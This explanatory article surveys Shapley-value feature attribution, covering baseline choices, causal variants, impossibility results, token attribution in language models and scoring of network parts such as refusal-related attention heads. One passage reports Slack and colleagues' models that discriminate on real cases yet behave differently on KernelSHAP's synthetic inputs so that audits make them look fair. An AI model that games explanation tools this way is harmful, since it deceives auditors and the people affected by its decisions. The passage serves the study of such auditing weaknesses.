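The dispute grew out of SHAP, a popular software package for explaining predictions. According to Janzing and colleagues, its developers, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined coalition values with conditional draws in 2017, then used independent draws as an approximation because they were easier to compute. Other researchers tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues think this was a mistake, because independent draws were the better definition.

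On this view, the model is a machine whose inputs cause its output. To find the effect of one input, we change it and leave the others alone, even if the inputs usually vary together. Setting some inputs by hand tells us nothing about the others, so we should draw the others from their ordinary distribution, independently of the values we set.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both methods on linear models, including models of smartphone sensor data. They defined the correct credit as a feature's coefficient times its distance from its average, which is exactly what independent draws give for a linear model, and independent draws came closer to it. The test shows that estimates of conditional scores differ from this quantity, but supporters of conditional draws already accept that they differ.

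Conditional draws are also hard to carry out because they need a distribution for each coalition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these distributions are typically unknown and have to be approximated. Using only exact matches in the data works badly. If no one else in the data shares any of a patient's measurements, the first feature to join identifies that patient completely, so every feature gets the same credit.

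*The many Shapley values for model explanation* shows this with a linear model of diabetes that ignores seven of the ten features. Exact matching gave credit to the unused features, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten credits identical. Counting near matches helps, but the credits then depend on how close a match must be to count.

The best argument for conditional draws is that they give the same credits to models that behave identically on real cases. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real case, so the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same output in all of them. Conditional draws give each feature a credit of 1/2 in both models. Independent draws give all the credit to x₁ in f and all of it to x₂ in g. If x₁ is a person's sex and x₂ is a perfect proxy for it, a company could reduce the score for sex to zero under independent draws by replacing f with g, without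 changing any decision.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues showed this on census data in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Independent draws gave the altered network a score of zero for sex, while conditional draws gave similar explanations for both networks.

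Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in 2020, according to Kumar and colleagues. They built models that discriminated in real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs used by KernelSHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values. The resulting explanations made the models look fair. If the estimated distributions are accurate, conditional draws stay close to real cases and leave less room for this kind of manipulation.

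A defender of independent draws can reply that a score of zero for sex is accurate if the altered model ignores that input. The score is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether deleting the input would change anything. But it doesn't show whether decisions correlate with people's sex, so an auditor checking for that would be wrong to take the zero as reassurance.

This reply works less well against another experiment by Frye and colleagues, who built a dataset of points with 20 features each. In an ordinary point, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In an outlier, the first five are close to one of those numbers and the rest are close to the other. A detector found every outlier, so those five features should get the most credit. Independent draws failed to give them the most credit for a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise and for two-thirds when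 it had the most. Conditional draws led to far fewer errors. Splicing two ordinary points together often produces a mixture of 0s and 1s, so the method with independent draws created new outliers while explaining the original one.

The same problem can arise with real data. Kumar and colleagues consider a model whose third input is the product of the first two. Drawing absent inputs independently will almost always contradict the other inputs, like giving a 3 by 4 metre room an area of 50 square metres. The model never learned to handle such inputs, but its output for them still affects the credits. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two methods a catch-22.

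Conditional draws can also understate what a model relies on. If the data contained nine copies of x₁ instead of one, each of the ten features would get a tenth of the credit, including the only one the model uses. *Feature Importance* makes the same point about scores based on predictive accuracy and warns that correcting for correlation introduces other biases.

### Adding knowledge of causes

Some researchers think the credits should also depend on how the features affect each other in the world. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) use conditional draws but drop the symmetry axiom. They average only over orders in which known causes join before their effects. In the two-feature example, whichever feature causes the other joins first and gets all the credit, even if it is x₂, which the model never reads.

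That can help trace a prediction to its origins. In the same census data, Frye, Rowat and Feige added age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small score under ordinary conditional draws, but it now had the largest, because it predicts several of the later features.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the coalition value instead:

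$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the present features to these values instead of observing them. Any absent features that the present ones affect in the real world then change too. Janzing and colleagues apply the same notation to the program's inputs, where typing a new value into one field leaves the other fields unchanged, so they draw the absent features independently of the present ones.

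The table shows the credits for x₁ and x₂ when the model reads only x₁.

| Cause of the match between x₁ and x₂ | Independent | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Something else causes both | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |

Heskes and colleagues object to giving x₂ credit in the last row, because changing x₂ would not affect x₁ or the prediction. They also split each credit into a direct part, which comes from the model's use of the feature, and an indirect part, which comes from the feature's effect on other features. In the middle row, x₁'s half is entirely direct and x₂'s half is entirely indirect. Reporting the two parts separately largely answers the complaint about unused features, because readers can see that the model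 doesn't use x₂.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. An autumn day and a winter day are both 13 degrees. If independent draws replace the absent features, the two predictions get identical explanations, though 13 degrees is warm for winter. Heskes and colleagues find this counterintuitive. For someone debugging the model, however, identical explanations are appropriate because the model did the same calculation on both days.

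Both causal methods need information that the data alone can't provide, and errors in that information can change the scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is true. When the output is 1, each feature gets a credit of 1/4. Heskes and colleagues point out that if an analyst wrongly assumes the first feature affects the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2. The causal values don't change if the assumed effect has zero strength. Frye and colleagues stress that their asymmetric method can use any partial causal knowledge available, but Kumar and colleagues see its sensitivity to that knowledge as a significant limitation.

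### From a score to a decision

Even with a well-chosen baseline, people may not be able to use the scores. Kumar and colleagues draw on research showing that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. With either kind of random draw, Shapley values explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction, and there may be no real case whose prediction equals that average. In the two-feature example, the average is 0, but every prediction is either 1 or −1.

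A feature's score can also lead people to take the wrong action. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model that gives a person a rating of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population, so the average rating is 0. Someone with x = 1 is rated 2, so x gets a credit of +2. Because x is above average and its credit is positive, this person might try to raise x further. But 2 is the highest possible rating, so any change in x would lower it.

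They also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues, who found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Better estimates wouldn't fix this misunderstanding, but it would help to state next to each score what replaced the absent features and what the prediction is being compared with.

### Taking a word out of a sentence

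With language models, the players are often words or tokens, and removing one produces a different text. Suppose a model judges whether the review "The film was not good" is negative, and an analyst wants the value of the coalition that excludes "not".

| Treatment of "not" | Text that the model receives | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The film was good | The text now makes the opposite claim |
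| Put a blank or mask in its place | The film was ___ good | The model may have no training with blanks |
| Draw a random word | The film was Tuesday good | The text is unnatural |
| Draw a likely word | The film was very good | The new word adds its own evidence |

Deleting part of a number can also change its value. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains the predictions language models make from tables written out as text, points out that removing the "5" from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0". It therefore treats each whole field as one player.

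Even replacing characters one at a time can change more than the analyst intends, because most language models split text into tokens in a way that depends on the surrounding characters. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) measured this effect in a DNA model. Sequences of 512 letters took up 111.5 tokens on average, rising to 142.3 after 20 letters were masked and 445.9 after 300 were masked. A change in the model's output could therefore come from the missing letters or from the new split.

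Researchers disagree about whether to use mask tokens to stand in for absent words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and argues that this removes their meaning without making the input unnatural. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, avoid masks for models that write text one token at a time, because masks lead these models to produce degenerate output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation. Its model learned by filling in masked tokens, so the mask came to represent missing information. Models that only learn to predict the next token, including most chatbots, have no such trained baseline, so the case for using masks with them is weak.

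*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and stops the model from attending to the hidden token. This keeps every other token in its place and avoids retokenizing the text. But as Basu and Chakraborty note, any intervention creates inputs that the model wasn't trained on.

When absent words are replaced with randomly drawn ones, a word's measured contribution can depend on which replacement was drawn. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) looks at the review "plot is fun but confusing", which the language model BERT classified as negative. In one conditional draw, "brief" replaced "confusing" and "practice" replaced "plot". BERT gave "practice is fun but brief" a 51% chance of being negative, and "plot is fun but brief" a 3% chance. Restoring "plot" therefore lowered the chance by 48 percentage points, mostly because "practice" was such an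 odd replacement.

Lu compared random and conditional draws on five datasets. Random draws did better on two sets of reviews and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On the other two, conditional draws could beat plain random draws, but only after Lu gave more weight to replacements that carried little information about the answer. Training the model that supplies the replacement words on the same kind of text also improved the conditional scores.

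Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the method of removing tokens matters in seven language models. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. They did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the original prediction than the explanation's top-ranked tokens did.

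| Model and text | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |

These explanations ranked tokens by the model's attention to them. Llama's explanations for sentence pairs looked good when tokens were deleted but worse than chance when they were replaced. Such large gaps were unusual, and the median gap on short texts was 1.7 percentage points. Still, switching between deletion and replacement moved 5 of 28 comparisons across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

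The experiment didn't test Shapley values, but the model's prediction when only some tokens remain is a coalition value. A token's Shapley value averages differences between many coalition values, so it also depends on how tokens are removed. That dependence could be stronger or weaker than these gaps suggest. The same issue arises when a reward model scores part of a response.

Some conclusions survive a change of baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared several ways of ranking tokens, first replacing removed tokens' internal representations with zeros and then with padding, the filler used to make texts the same length. On Llama and Qwen models, its own methods ranked the same relative to the comparison methods under both baselines. But zeros and padding are both blank, so this is a milder test than switching from deletion to replacement words.

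Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both deletion and replacement and treating any gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. Computing Shapley values both ways roughly doubles the number of model calls, but it would show whether a word's high score depends on what the analyst put in its place.

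## Do Shapley scores show which features or tokens a model relies on?

Even when an analyst has chosen a baseline and computed every score exactly, the axioms don't imply that the model ignores a feature with a score of zero, or that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, though many readers will interpret the scores this way.

Under the null-player axiom, a feature that the model never uses gets a score of zero, given a fixed reference or independent draws. A nonzero score therefore shows that the model uses the feature somewhere, though perhaps only for inputs very different from the one being explained. But a feature that the model uses can also get zero, because its marginal contributions can cancel out.

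### From regression to SHAP

Lipovetsky and Conklin applied Shapley values to regression in 2001, and Strumbelj and Kononenko used them to explain individual predictions in 2010. According to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), Strumbelj and Kononenko promised that the scores would reflect any effect a feature might have on the output. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP made the method popular. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) quotes a count of more than 34,000 citations by May 2025.

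Some users read a score of zero as "no effect". In a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer drug trials, Liu and colleagues concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two groups of patients. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives this conclusion as an example of an inference that the scores can't support in general.

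### Four loan models with one applicant

A hypothetical bank's model takes only an applicant's income band, from 1 to 5, and outputs the probability of approving a loan. The five bands are equally common, and the applicant is in band 3. Because the model has only one feature, the efficiency axiom makes that feature's Shapley score equal to the output for this applicant minus the average output.

| Model | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | Average | Score in band 3 |
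|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Moving up to income band 4 would help the applicant under model A, hurt them under B and make no difference under C, but income has the same Shapley score in all three. Models A and D give identical outputs in bands 2 to 4, yet income's score is +0.2 in one and zero in the other.

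Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any scoring method that is both complete, their word for efficient, and linear. Linear here means that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP with independent draws and integrated gradients both meet these conditions.

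Conditional draws can break linearity when features are correlated, since they can credit a feature that the model ignores. They still don't avoid the problem in the table, because with a single feature there is nothing to condition on.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include ones that behave in any given way near the applicant and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores do reveal how the model behaves.

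Success is defined by a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that a higher income helps the applicant, and the alternative that it hurts. The user sees only the scores and then rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all models for which the alternative is true. For every rule the user might follow, the theorem shows that

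$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the scores and rejects at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which meets this bound. Nobody using the scores can do better, because models A and B produce the same score and the user must therefore reject with the same probability, p, in both cases. Sensitivity can't be higher than p, and specificity can't be higher than 1 − p. The proof constructs such a pair of models for any two local behaviours the user wants to tell apart.

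This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might rarely produce such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For a simple family of one-feature models with a random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the score disagrees with that of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They used the scores to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

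Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, such as the gradient (the model's slope at the example), sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence against exact Shapley values because the software estimated the scores by masking blocks of pixels, while the test varied single pixels.

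### Changing the baseline or asking the model

The theorem assumes efficiency and linearity, but not symmetry. Bilodeau and colleagues blame efficiency because it makes the scores add up to a total that has little to do with local changes. They also blame the baseline, which makes the scores depend on the model's behaviour far from the example.

The loan models suggest that the baseline is the more basic problem. With one feature, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score all equal v(income) − v(nothing), so switching to a rule without efficiency would leave the table unchanged. A nearby baseline would help. With band 4 as the fixed reference, the scores are −0.1 for model A, +0.1 for B and 0 for C, which correctly shows what the applicant would gain or lose by moving up. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood.

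Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, one can try random nearby values and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output can't change faster than L units per unit of the feature. The user wants to detect a change of at least ε in the output when the feature moves by up to δ. With n random queries, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

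$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Five queries give a sensitivity of 92% when L = 1, the feature change is 0.05 and the output change is 0.01. The number of queries needed rises exponentially when several features can change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would guarantee a sensitivity of over 90%.

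### An alarm with an irrelevant switch

Other critics call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is a minimal explanation if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation and irrelevant otherwise. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that Shapley values conflict with this definition of relevance even when computed exactly.

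Suppose an alarm system has a master switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds if the switch is on and exactly one sensor has failed. Right now the switch is on, all three sensors work, and the alarm is silent. The working sensors are enough to guarantee silence, whether the switch is on or off. This is the only minimal explanation for the silence, so the switch is irrelevant.

We calculate the Shapley values by assuming that each absent input is equally likely to take either of its values. A coalition's value is then the chance that the alarm sounds, given the values of the inputs in the coalition.

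| Sensors known to work | Chance of alarm if the switch is unknown | Chance if the switch is known to be on | Switch's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, so the switch's score is the average of the last column, about 0.17. Each sensor scores about −0.12, which makes the irrelevant switch's score the largest in absolute terms. The function comes from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, and the switch and sensors are added here as an illustration. They prove that similar functions exist for any number of features from four up.

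Marques-Silva and Huang measured how often such conflicts occur by checking all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. An irrelevant feature had the top score in 1.9% of the functions.

These percentages make the problem look more common than it is for a typical prediction, because a function counts toward them if even one input shows the problem. Across about a million combinations of function and input, Marques-Silva and Huang found that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 105,184 (about 10%) and ranked first in 1,664 (0.16%). Trained models are also not a random sample of all possible functions, so neither set of percentages measures how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

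### Is relevance the right standard?

The switch's score is defensible. Without any information, the chance of an alarm is 3/16, and the scores divide the difference between that and the actual output of 0. The working sensors make an alarm less likely, and the switch makes one more likely. The scores correctly describe what each fact contributes when some of the others are unknown.

Marques-Silva and Huang reject a defence based on the signs of the scores, arguing that the switch plays no role in keeping the alarm silent and that changing the prediction never requires changing the switch. This is true while all the sensors work, but if one fails, the position of the switch determines whether anyone hears about it. An engineer worried about such a failure has good reason to care about the switch, while someone who only wants to know why the alarm is silent now can ignore it. The example shows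 that a Shapley score is a poor guide to relevance, but a user might want to know about more than relevance.

Shapley values are harder to defend in a simpler example from Létoffé and colleagues, a model with two yes-or-no features. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. Suppose both features are 1. The first feature alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is zero and the second feature's is 1/4. Learning the first feature raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 if the second is still unknown, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if the second is already known, and these two changes cancel out. Létoffé and colleagues also describe models with smoothly varying outputs that have the same problem.

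In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanations fundamentally flawed. A year later, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, put the blame on the coalition value instead of the Shapley value itself. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts the same diagnosis. The proposed replacement is

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

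For the alarm, this is the unanimity game for the three sensors, so each sensor gets 1/3 and the switch gets zero. In the two-feature model, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets zero. With this coalition value, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Learning another feature's value can't undo a guarantee, so marginal contributions are never negative and can't cancel out.

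Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder change, in which v(S) is the probability of getting the same prediction. They tested it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of these inputs, and the modified version never did. But this change would not help with the alarm, because replacing the chance of an alarm with the chance of silence only reverses the signs, so the switch would still have the largest score.

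The stricter version has drawbacks too. It gives no credit to a feature that raises the probability of a prediction from 50% to 99%, because 99% is not a guarantee. For some families of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley scores can be computed efficiently, but computing the stricter scores is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

For complex models, a tool called nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, which can make the guarantee too easy to obtain. For example, if no other input in the sample has the same age and blood pressure as a patient, those two features count as sufficient even if the model doesn't use them.

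Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits, though they describe the rankings as having essentially no correlation. The low figures show that the choice of coalition value matters a great deal, but not that nuSHAP's ranking is more useful.

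### When features carry the same information

The examples so far treat the features as independent. In *Feature Importance*, the statisticians Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman study correlated features. They score features across a whole dataset and base the value of a coalition S on how well its features predict an outcome.

Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus some noise, where each feature has a variance of 1 and each weight is either 1 or 0. Let v(S) be the amount of the outcome's variance that the features in S can explain. The table gives the first feature's scores in four cases.

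| Features with a weight of 1 | Relation between the features | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | Independent | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | All identical | 0 | 0.1 |
| The other nine | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| The other nine | All identical | 0 | 8.1 |

In the second row, the first feature gets only a tenth of the credit, as in the earlier example with nine copies. In the last row, the same feature has no weight in the formula but gets 8.1, a tenth of the explained variance of 81. (*Feature Importance* prints a formula that would give 100 here, more than the ten features explain together.) Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values don't solve the problem of correlation, contrary to some claims in the literature.

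When the features are identical, no one could tell from any dataset which of them has the weight. Verdinelli and Wasserman would prefer to say that the first feature's importance can't be estimated, though they call this a matter of opinion. A score of 0.1 or 8.1 doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

Verdinelli and Wasserman question the symmetry and null-player axioms as well as efficiency. They see no reason to care how a score behaves for models that nobody would use, but symmetry and the null-player axiom refer to every coalition, including many that predict badly.

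They recommend a modified leave-one-out score, which divides the loss of accuracy by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. Suppose a feature in a linear model has a weight of 2 and a variance of 1, and the other features predict three-quarters of that variance. Removing the feature reduces accuracy by 4 × 1/4 = 1 unit, and dividing by 1/4 gives 4, the square of its weight. If the other features predict it perfectly, the score is 0 divided by 0, so the analyst can at least see that the question has no answer. In nonlinear models, correlation can still distort the modified score.

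### Words in a prompt

With language models, people usually want to know whether a word matters to a response. Suppose a model's probability of refusing the request "How do I kill a Python process?" depends on only two words in the request, and we represent a word's absence by deleting it.

| Words present | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "kill" only | 0.8 |
| "Python" only | 0 |
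| Both | 0 |

The Shapley values are +0.4 for "kill" and −0.4 for "Python". But the model answers the full request, and it would still answer if "kill" were deleted. The score for "kill" comes entirely from prompts without "Python". It could help a tester find words that trigger needless refusals, but it does little to show what this response depends on. Deleting "Python" also has an effect twice the size of its score.

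*TokenSHAP* (2024) treats the tokens of a prompt as players. Its coalition value is the similarity between the model's responses to the shortened prompt and to the full one. This works with commercial models that reveal only their text, but the scores show which words help to reproduce the original response, regardless of its quality. A similarity measure based on shared words could also rate "It is safe to mix these chemicals" and "It is not safe to mix these chemicals" as nearly identical, although they give opposite advice. For questions about safety, the probability of refusing or of giving a harmful answer would be a better coalition value.

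One test in *TokenSHAP* added random words to prompts and checked whether they received low scores. This assumes that random words have little effect on the model. Behnam Mohammadi's *Wait, It's All Token Noise?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. He used Shapley values to study language models standing in for people in a consumer-choice experiment and in tests of cognitive biases. He found that words carrying very little information had a disproportionate influence on the models' decisions, an effect he called "token noise".

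If Mohammadi is right, an accurate method should sometimes give high scores to words that look meaningless. A test that always counts such scores as errors would favour explanations that seem sensible to people over ones that are true of the model. However, Mohammadi's evidence also comes from Shapley values, which are calculated partly from prompts with many words missing, and some of the influence could come from those broken prompts. Researchers could check this by rewording the uninformative parts of a complete prompt and seeing whether the decision they care about changes.

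*TokenShapley* (2025) instead looks for the words in a source document that support a particular word in a model's response, such as a name or a year. It treats the document's tokens as the players, stores the model's internal representations of them, and uses Shapley values to measure how much each token helps a nearest-neighbour search predict the word in the response. On four benchmarks, it identified the supporting text 11% to 23% more accurately than the comparison methods. This is good evidence that it can help people check citations, but weaker evidence about what the model relied on, because a passage can support an answer the model had already learned in training.

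A more direct test is to change the text, for instance by deleting the irrelevant sentence in the trolley example, and run the model again. Basu and Chakraborty's results show why one kind of change may not be enough.

The same approach works for reward models. Suppose a response opens with "Great question!", those words have a high Shapley value, and a developer suspects that the reward model favours flattery. The developer can add the phrase to several hundred responses and measure the change in reward. Adding an equally long neutral opening to the same responses would show how much of the change comes from flattery rather than length.

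## Can Shapley values find the parts of a network that produce a behaviour?

The players so far have been pieces of a model's input. They can also be parts of the network, such as neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Then v(S) is the network's score on some task when only the parts in S are working. A developer who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour, or protect a good one, could use the credits to choose which parts to edit.

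### Switching parts off

A typical calculation has five steps.

1. Choose the parts to score, and leave the rest of the network on.
2. Choose some inputs and a score, such as the average probability of refusing a harmful request.
3. Choose what replaces the output of a part that is off.
4. Put the parts in a random order, switch them off one by one, and record how much the score falls each time.
5. Repeat with new orders and average the falls for each part.

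Switching parts off in one order is the same as adding them in the reverse order, so averaging each part's effect across orders estimates its Shapley value. The network's weights stay fixed.

Researchers call the replacement in step 3 an ablation, and it raises the same problems as the baseline for input features. Suppose a neuron's output is usually between 4 and 6. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, a value that later layers may never have received. Mean ablation replaces it with 5, which keeps the output at its usual level but removes the information carried by its variation. Resample ablation uses the neuron's output on another input, perhaps 4.3. This removes all the neuron's information about the prompt if the other input is an unrelated text, but only its information about the name if the other input is the same prompt with one name changed.

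### Thirty filters out of 17,216

The best-known early example is *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020). The players were the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, and the score was classification accuracy. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. Ghorbani and Zou used mean ablation, although they call it "zeroing out".

Two shortcuts made this feasible. The first was to stop working through an order once accuracy fell below a threshold and count all later contributions as zero. The second was to keep sampling a filter only while its confidence interval included the 100th-highest score, since only the top 100 filters were needed. On a smaller network, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples by a factor of about 11 and left the ranking almost unchanged. The Inception-v3 run used about 3,000 orders and took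 21 hours on 100 machines. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the same sampling method.

Removing the ten highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing twenty cut it to 8%, and removing thirty reduced it to chance. Removing twenty randomly chosen filters did not change accuracy. Matching these drops with neuron conductance, a gradient-based method that took about as long to run, required removing twice as many filters. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that mattered for a single class of image, such as zebras, and Shapley values found these more effectively than leave-one-out scores.

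The scores also helped repair networks. Removing the filters with the most negative scores from a network that classified gender from photographs raised its accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 cut the success rate of an attack with altered images from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by seven percentage points. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the repair could design a new attack against the edited network.

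### Heads, experts and layers in language models

Multilingual models tend to get worse at each language as they learn more languages. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) used Shapley values to score the attention heads of such models. Removing the heads that interfered with a target language improved results by up to 24.7%.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, which has 32 layers of eight "experts" each and a router that sends each token to two experts per layer. They scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 orderings of the experts, which required up to 256,000 coalition values and took almost nine days on one A100 GPU.

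They then tested the arithmetic scores on school math problems, which the intact model solved about 65% of the time. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%. Removing a single high-scoring expert reduced it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking carries over to new problems, but the test doesn't include a ranking based on removing experts one at a time, which would have needed only 257 evaluations.

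In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers to make models smaller and faster. For the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, they measured 8,000 coalitions of layers on ten short passages of text and trained a small network to predict the scores of other coalitions. They then used its predictions for 80,000 coalitions to score the layers. The process took about half an hour on one GPU.

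After Ding and colleagues removed 12 layers from Llama 2, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 38, compared with 58 for SLEB, which removes one layer at a time and rescores the others after each removal. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) But SLEB did slightly better when only three layers were removed, and much better on the same text when 12 layers were removed from Llama 3 8B. Ding and colleagues' method had only a small advantage on practical tasks. With 12 layers removed from Llama 2, its average accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 38.1% for SLEB and 61.9% for the full model.

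Some scores named after Shapley don't measure what happens when parts of the network are missing. *SHAPE* (2026) ranks experts by how often the router uses them together, and states that this does not recover the exact Shapley value. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores the 704 attention heads of TinyLlama using a coalition value based on how spread out their attention is. The heads it ranks as most important are in the middle layers, but a head can have an unusual attention pattern without having much effect on the answer.

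### Backup parts and refusal

Single ablations can understate a part's importance because other parts may take over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. If switching it off lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model caused another layer to compensate. The model had been trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts and had been proposed as the reason models learn to compensate.

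This matters for safety research, which has mostly relied on simpler scores to find the heads behind refusals. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) introduced one called Ships. For a head h and a set D of harmful prompts, *SafeSeek* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{Ships}(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \max\bigl(0,\; P(\text{refusal} \mid x) - P(\text{refusal} \mid x,\, h \text{ off})\bigr)$$

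This is a leave-one-out score that counts a prompt as zero if removing the head makes refusal more likely. A head that raises the chance of refusal by 0.2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest would score 0.1, although its average effect is zero. A companion method, Sahara, builds a set of safety heads by adding one head at a time. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), which also studies safety heads, says its method ignores interactions and suggests Shapley values as a possible direction for other parts of the network.

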